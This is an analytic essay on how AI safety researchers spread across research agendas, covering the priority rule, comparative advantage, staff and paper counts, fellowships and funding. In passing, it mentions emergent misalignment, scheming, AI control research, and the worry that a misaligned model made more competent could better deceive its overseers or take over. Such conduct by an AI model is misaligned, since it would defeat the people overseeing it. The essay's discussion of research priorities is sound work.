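Kitcher's selfish chemists spread out well because they want a prize that only one person can win. Science has a similar prize under the priority rule, which gives credit to the first scientist to make a discovery and little or nothing to anyone who makes it slightly later. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule is best understood as a way of dividing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. A scientist who joins a crowded programme has little chance of being first, so the rule pushes her towards programmes where an extra person does more to raise the chance of success.

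Others doubt that the rule works so well. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher and Strevens's defence of the rule relies on strong unstated assumptions about how well findings replicate, and that the rule systematically discourages people from checking whether published discoveries are true. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that, because of how news of discoveries spreads through a scientific community, the rule can put some people at a disadvantage instead of simply dividing labour efficiently. Checking is particularly important in AI safety, because a company that relies on a safety method that doesn't work is worse off than one that knows it has no method.

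AI safety researchers also respond to incentives that have little to do with being first. They need a post, a supervisor and something to show for a year's work. These rewards don't fall as an agenda becomes more crowded, and they sometimes rise, because a popular agenda has more mentors, shared code and reviewers who understand the paper. Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) reports a study which found that scientists choose incremental advances over risky leaps as their disciplines mature. The study's researchers thought this made science slower and more expensive than necessary, and blamed personal incentives that are poorly aligned with the field's needs.

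Training can also preserve a bad split indefinitely, because mentors usually teach their own agenda. If 100 researchers are divided 90 to 10 between two agendas and each trains one newcomer, the next split is 180 to 20. The field's chance rises from 0.64 to 0.676, but persuading 28 of the original researchers to switch to the smaller agenda would have raised it to 0.682 without training anyone.

A newcomer who shares the field's goal can resist some of this, but only if there is a job for her to take. If the outsider has ten researchers and no money for an eleventh, she can't contribute there, and the 90 to 10 split may last even though nobody in the field thinks it is right.

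### When researchers disagree

Researchers can end up better divided between agendas when they disagree about which is more promising. If 100 researchers each follow the method they think is more likely to work, and all of them judge accurately, they will all choose the same one. But if 38 of them mistakenly favour the less promising method, they will be divided perfectly between the two.

Kitcher's historical examples are of this kind. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists still defended phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. Kitcher thinks it was no bad thing that Joseph Priestley and a few others gave this mistaken theory every last chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift and turned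 out to be right. The community benefited from having a stubborn minority in both cases, since it could not know in advance which minority would be right.

Disagreement changes the allocation of researchers less when they already consider their marginal contributions. Suppose 80 researchers think the favourite has a ceiling of 0.6 and the outsider 0.3, while the other 20 think the reverse. The 20 join the outsider. The 80 want a total of 38 people there, so they send only 18 of their own. The outsider still gets 38 people, as it would if everyone shared the majority's view, though 20 of them now come from the minority.

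If the two camps have 50 people each, everybody works on the agenda they believe in and the split is 50 to 50. Each camp thinks this split is wrong, but by either camp's estimate it leaves the field less than one percentage point worse off. Researchers in such a field might well spend more effort arguing about the split than it is worth.

The argument so far assumes that each extra researcher adds something, however little. It breaks down when people disagree about whether an agenda does harm. If a line of work reveals more about how to build dangerous systems than about how to control them, each additional person makes things worse, and one person who wrongly thinks it is safe is enough to start it. Suppose 20 people independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Philosophers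 call this the unilateralist's curse. A researcher who finds that nobody else is working on a promising idea should ask whether others missed it or decided against it.

### Ana, Ben and comparative advantage

In all of these examples, researchers are interchangeable. When they differ, it also matters who works in which area. Suppose areas A and B each have one place, and there are two people to fill them.

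| | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 |

Ana is better than Ben at both A and B, and she is better at A than at B. If she takes the place in A, she produces 10 and Ben has to take B, where he produces 3, for a total of 13. If Ana takes B and Ben takes A, they produce 8 and 9, for a total of 17. Ana produces 2 less in B than in A, whereas Ben produces 6 less. Because her loss is smaller, Ana has a comparative advantage in B, even though it is her weaker area.

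This is another case of counting the marginal contribution. If Ana takes A, she produces 10, but the field loses 6 because Ben moves to an area that suits him badly. If she chose by her personal fit for the two jobs, she would take A, however accurately she measured that fit.

In August 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article by Benjamin Todd on whether people should play to their comparative advantage when choosing a career. The site lists it under personal fit and has a separate topic for community and coordination. Either topic would be reasonable, because Ana's choice depends on both her own abilities and what Ben will do.

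One objection is that individuals cannot estimate their comparative advantage. Two of the four numbers in the table are about Ben, whom Ana may never have met or even heard of. Her best choice also depends on whether he applies. If the chance that he applies is q, the field gets 8 + 9q on average when Ana takes B and 10 + 3q when she takes A, so she should take B only if q is more than a third.

Other candidates matter as well. If a third person, Cal, would produce 7.5 in B, the field does best with Ana in A and Cal in B, which gives 17.5 and leaves Ben free to do something else. Ana's comparative advantage therefore depends on everybody who might take either job, and it can change whenever somebody joins or leaves the field. People who estimate their own comparative advantage by looking at those around them will often get an answer that reflects only who happens to be nearby.

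Comparative advantage also depends on places being limited. If both areas could take any number of people, Ben could join A alongside Ana, and she would have no reason to leave room for him. Comparative advantage matters most when a small team has one vacancy, and much less when someone is choosing between broad agendas that all need more good people.

These are strong reasons not to base a career on comparative advantage alone. Ana would be giving up work she is better at, and possibly some career capital, based on guesses about strangers. But she doesn't need to know all four numbers, only whether Ben would lose more than she would by working in B. Sometimes that is obvious, for example when she has a background in computer security and the other good candidates for A have no experience in it.

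Employers can often fill in part of the table because they have seen the other applicants. Ruth could ask the control team who would take the placement if she turned it down, and how much worse they expect that person to be. If they say the runner-up is nearly as good and has nothing else lined up, she has less reason to go than her own calculations suggest, and if there is no runner-up, she has more reason.

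## How researchers are spread across AI safety agendas

Several people have tried to count how many researchers work on each AI safety agenda, and their answers differ a lot because they counted different things.

### Counting people

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff were working on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. He found organisations with an AI research tool and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. His list of 70 technical organisations suggests that staff numbers have been growing by about 21% a year.

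McAleese gave each organisation a single category. The organisations still active in 2025 have about 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 11 in control and 8 in agent foundations. Another 210 fall into a "miscellaneous" category that includes scalable oversight and robustness.

These totals are less reliable than they look. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers are counted under interpretability, although the interpretability team is only one of the company's 13 safety teams. The control total consists of ten people at the nonprofit Redwood Research and one at the small group Luthien, so it leaves out the control teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One organisation is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese also accepted a commenter's more basic criticism that the list covers only people at organisations known for AI safety. It therefore misses academics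 who do the same work under another name, and probably many researchers at Chinese institutes.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates how many people work on each agenda, rather than at each organisation. Its estimates are 100 to 200 people for reverse-engineering models, 50 to 100 for sparse coding (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders), more than 100 for safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and 5 to 50 for control. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates 2 to 20 people for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

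The Arb team that made these estimates spent about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of them. The same person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the figures would count some people more than once. The largest figure is more than 500, for "iterative alignment", which means improving a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its outputs. Most of those people work on ordinary product training at AI companies. The figure nearly equals McAleese's total for the whole field, so the size of AI safety research depends heavily on whether they are counted.

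### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than researchers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety was a main concern of 2,182 of them. The most common topics were interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). Together, these three made up 72% of the safety papers.

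Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. These shares fell while the total grew from 34 safety papers to 1,282. Agent foundations stayed roughly level, going from six papers to about eight, while interpretability and related work grew from 19 to about 417. Silva also marks the 2020 shares as unstable because they are based on so few papers.

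The count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. This matters most for agendas whose researchers rarely submit to big conferences. The table compares the three sources on the six agendas, using each source's closest matching categories.

| Agenda | Silva: conference papers, 2020–2025 | McAleese: staff in 2025 | *Shallow review*: outputs in the year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
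| Interpretability | 761 | 122 | 202 |
| Evaluations | 115 | 100 | 126 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | not separate | 18 |
| Control | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Robustness, with red-teaming | 549 | not separate | 57 |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Interpretability is about 380 times as large as control by conference papers, 11 times by staff, and 9 times by the outputs in Arb's survey. The conference count is misleading because companies and nonprofits do much of the research on control and post it straight online. The survey is biased the other way, but less so. Its team collected about 3,300 links, including every post on the Alignment Forum, but acknowledges that it mostly captured work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

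The category definitions that people give AI models for sorting papers from abstracts also affect the result, and can determine which agenda comes first. Another research team had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences. Of 1,882 papers that they counted as safety, Silva's method put only 27% in the same class and moved most of the rest to reliability or general machine learning. A separate count of papers at three of the conferences, with similar categories and an AI model from the same family, found that adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Silva has interpretability far ahead in 2020, probably because Silva's rules treat attacks on image classifiers as a reliability problem.

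### Is any agenda crowded or neglected?

Silva argues that safety research neglects control, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities and biological risk, which together account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, although fear of catastrophe is the field's main public justification. The figure is accurate for conferences, but the claim is much too strong for the whole field, since Arb's survey lists 22 outputs on control from a single year.

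The other claim, Silva's main argument, is that AI safety ignores harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 abstracts names Black or African-diaspora communities, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the study's definitions put most work on social bias in a separate class for AI ethics. Silva therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This is good evidence that researchers generally treat racial harm as a matter for AI ethics rather than AI safety. Whether the problem is neglected depends on how well AI ethics deals with it and whether safety researchers would have something to add.

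Some people argue that AI safety research as a whole is crowded. In an October 2025 post, a manager at an AI safety organisation advised aspiring researchers to consider running programmes, managing research or making grants instead. Fellowships receive thousands of applicants for a small number of places, while organisations struggle to fill these other roles. Two readers asked for numbers, which the post did not give, and suspected that the other roles might be just as competitive because people without a technical background can also apply. Applicants per position would be a better measure of crowding than staff numbers, but only if somebody collects the figures for both research and the other roles.

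Even a perfect count of people couldn't show which agenda needs more of them. Control may be small because people have overlooked it, or because it has room for only a few teams with access to a company's most advanced models. Safeguards work can employ many engineers because each new product needs safeguards. Agent foundations may suit only people with unusual mathematical ability. A large agenda can still need more people if it is promising enough, as the favourite was in the example with 25 researchers.

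The estimates are also too vague for the purpose. On the curve from that example, a newcomer to an agenda with 5 people adds more than nine times as much as a newcomer to one with 50, and Arb's estimate for control is 5 to 50 people. Ruth couldn't learn from the survey which of these situations she would be joining, but the control team could tell her in an hour what they would do with one more person.

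Researchers also disagree about what the work is for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things that people call AI alignment. The first is that a system reliably does what its developers want. The second is that its use doesn't worsen society, for instance by spreading misinformation or entrenching discrimination. The third is that a very capable system doesn't pursue goals of its own and take over. Some work helps with one and harms another. Making models hallucinate less serves the first two, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes a misaligned system more competent and better at deceiving its overseers. Measuring progress by counting "alignment papers" would therefore include work that some alignment researchers consider harmful.

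Control research, Ruth's own option, is an example. One reader of Arb's survey commented that it seems to increase the chance of catastrophe because it makes early warning signs less likely to appear. To that reader, 5 to 50 people is already too many. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers state which ideal they are working towards and use narrower terms. Counts would then at least add up papers that share an aim.

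### What sends people where they go

Fellowship applicants can choose only among the mentors on offer. The manager who wrote about non-research roles estimated that each programme has fewer than 30 places, which is probably too low for the largest ones. But when thousands of people apply, mentors' selections affect which agendas fellows work on much more than applicants' preferences do. MATS is now large enough for this to affect the whole field. In the separate count of papers at three conferences, it was the lead organisation on 48 papers, compared with 42 for Google DeepMind.

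Jobs also affect how researchers are spread across agendas. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have teams for interpretability, oversight, evaluations and robustness, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have control teams. None of the three has an agent foundations team, although a Google DeepMind working group on the incentives of AI systems does related theory. Researchers who want paid work in agent foundations have to look to small nonprofits.

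One organisation's decision can change the size of a small agenda. McAleese lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as having ten people in agent foundations until 2024, and as an advocacy organisation with five people after that. The other three agent foundations groups on his list have eight people between them, so the institute's change of mission removed more than half of the agenda's listed staff. Individual career trials could not plausibly have had as much effect.

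Funding is harder to trace by agenda. *Methodology*, a page by the team behind Arb's survey, explains that the 2025 edition doesn't total public funding. The best evidence comes from the acknowledgements in conference papers. The same count that put MATS first found 120 papers acknowledging Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and 10 acknowledging the next philanthropic funder. When one funder is that dominant, its call for proposals comes close to a list of the agendas that can get funding. The Arb team includes that call among existing maps of the field, along with the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

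Researchers also move quickly into fashionable topics. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. Within the year, Arb's survey listed 17 outputs on the topic and an estimated 10 to 50 people working on it. A rush like this can be sensible, because a surprising result raises many questions that a newcomer can answer in a few weeks. But sparse coding had 44 outputs in the same year, more than any other interpretability agenda, even though Google DeepMind's team decided that year to give it lower priority. Some of those papers were probably well under way when the team announced its decision.

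### How much comes from individual exploration?

Researchers who switch agendas probably have little effect on how the field is spread. By McAleese's figures, at least half of the people in the field in 2025 had arrived since 2022. Even if one in ten of the 300 people in the field in 2022 had changed agenda in those three years, only 30 people would have moved, while at least 300 newcomers chose an agenda for the first time. The spread therefore depends mainly on where newcomers start, and for most of them that depends on which mentor or employer accepted them.

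Most conference papers also come from people whom fellowships and career advisers may never reach. In the count of three conferences, only about 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with checkable full text had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on the count's list. The check missed an estimated 10% of such links, too few to make much difference. The other authors are mostly machine learning researchers at universities and companies, and they seem to choose topics in response to new technology. Silva attributes the growth in red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chat models, which gave people something new to attack and fix. Researchers could take up this work without first comparing six agendas.

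However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on", and that he rarely gets to assign anybody a topic. This suggests that established researchers at OpenAI have a good deal of freedom to choose their topics. But they use it after OpenAI has hired them, often for skills they learned in their first agenda.

Fellowships could answer the question better than any of these counts, by comparing applicants' rankings of mentors with the agendas those people work on three years later. If most fellows stay with the agenda they were first placed in, including those who got their fourth choice, then how fellowships allocate places matters far more to the field than advice about exploring.

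### Should anyone decide the shares?

The disagreement began in the comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*. One commenter thought that the community should ideally estimate how many of its members should do PhDs, allowing for personal fit. Because timelines had shortened, the best number had plausibly fallen, so people should need a better fit than before to justify a PhD. The commenter feared that if advisers told everybody not to worry about timelines, the community would move further from the best allocation.

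Alex Lawsen replied that they probably disagreed about how much the best allocation had changed. He thought the more important disagreement was whether it makes sense to decide first what fraction of the community should do what. He thought it usually doesn't, but admitted that he hadn't argued for this view.

One argument for his view is that a planner who fixes the shares would need to know how promising each agenda is, how much each extra person adds, and how well each person fits each agenda. The planner would have to guess the first two, and only the individuals have much idea of the third. Small mistakes in the split also do the field little harm, as the example with 100 researchers showed, so precision would gain little. And a planned share can be out of date within a year in a field that grows by 20% a year.

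The commenter also has a good point, because advisers influence the shares even if they haven't thought about them. A popular post that reassures people about PhDs will lead more people to do one, and the commenter suspected that Lawsen's post would have this effect. Funders have to decide on shares whenever they set a budget.

The commenter's idea of a higher bar for personal fit lets an adviser use an estimate without deciding what share of researchers each area should have. Suppose she believes that one more person of average ability does 1.5 times as much good in control as in interpretability. She can tell everyone to choose interpretability only if their productivity, relative to the average researcher in the area, would be more than 1.5 times as high there as in control. If this ratio is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5 among 100 newcomers, 50 will choose control. If control fills up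 and she lowers the bar to 1.2, 35 of the next 100 will choose control. She doesn't need to know how fit is distributed.

Someone still has to set the bar, and its level depends on how many people are already in each agenda and what they lack. Lawsen seems right that individual choices should determine the shares. But people will choose well only if they have the kind of estimate the commenter wanted, and at present most have only a rough sense that some agendas are popular.

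### Publishing counts

People have already tried publishing counts. Arb's survey has appeared every year since 2023 and grown from about 200 links to 800, partly because the field grew and partly because the team looked harder. McAleese published his first count in 2022. The classification of papers at three conferences has a website where anyone can search the papers and read the AI model's reason for categorising each one as it did.

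Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this changes which areas people choose to work in. Its most likely benefit is to show people more options, as the survey aims to do for new researchers. Ruth could learn from the survey that an area exists and who works on it, which is more useful to her than the estimate of its size. Years are hard to compare because the team redraws its categories for each edition. It currently splits interpretability into 14 entries and gives control one, so comparing single entries understates how much larger interpretability is.

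Publishing early drafts of such counts has made them more accurate. Readers told McAleese about organisations he had missed. A reader of Arb's survey reported that the titles of three papers in one entry appeared to be made up, although the links were correct, and the current version has different titles. The survey's team is considering updating it continuously instead of annually, which would make it less likely that many people rush into an area that has already filled up. The counts would be much more useful for choosing between agendas if they included how many applicants each team turned away and what it would do with another person.

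### Writing up failed trials

Researchers have also tried this, but not routinely. Google DeepMind's account of its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders is the best-known case. Arb's survey lists it among the criticisms of sparse coding, where a newcomer will see it. The 44 outputs from the same year can't show that people ignored the warning, because it came out about a third of the way through the year and papers take months to finish. The counts for 2026 will be better evidence.

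The survey also keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, which warns newcomers that work on them has stopped. An agenda can stop because its idea failed or because its only researcher left for a better job, so adding a sentence on the reason would help the next person decide whether to revive it. *Methodology* notes that technical criticism of agendas is fairly rare. This is understandable, since researchers get little credit for it and may later need a job from the people they criticised.

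### Steering people differently

Advisers could spread people out by giving them different suggestions. The manager who recommended non-research roles did so partly to diversify the field, comparing it to an index fund and arguing that it benefits from including people with unusual careers. But everyone who reads a public post gets the same suggestion, which diversifies the field only if few of them follow it.

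One-to-one advisers are better placed to spread people across agendas, because they know what they told earlier advisees. When someone can't choose between two agendas, an adviser could toss a coin for them, as Levitt did with his volunteers, and ask a year later what they are working on and how it is going. People who were already undecided would lose little, and the tosses would spread them out. This would also provide evidence, which the field lacks, on whether advice changes careers at all. No adviser appears to have published such a test for research agendas.

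### Reserving places for small agendas

Steering newcomers is much easier than persuading established researchers to move, so fellowships are the obvious way to change how researchers are spread across agendas. The field on McAleese's list has about 620 people and grows 21% a year, adding roughly 130 people annually. If newcomers divide in the same proportions as existing staff, fewer than two a year will join the eight people in agent foundations. Ten reserved fellowship places would more than double the number of people working on it in one year.

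However, most of the eight would have to supervise somebody, leaving less time for their own research, and the three organisations that employ them would have to find money for ten more people afterwards. Otherwise the fellows would finish with training in agent foundations and apply for jobs in interpretability. Reserved places would therefore work only if a funder also committed to paying for the jobs. The programme would also have to turn away ten applicants from larger agendas, but with thousands of people applying, those agendas would probably lose little.

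No fellowship seems to have published results from a scheme like this. The closest attempt in Arb's survey is a programme at the company AE Studio, where about 15 people look for neglected ideas about alignment, work with theorists who need engineers, and build prototypes. The survey lists three outputs from it in the year to November 2025. AE Studio favours methods that improve a model's safety and abilities together, because companies would then want to adopt them. Researchers who worry most about takeover might see some of these methods as a step backwards, so people who agree that the field should support neglected ideas can still disagree about which ones deserve the places.
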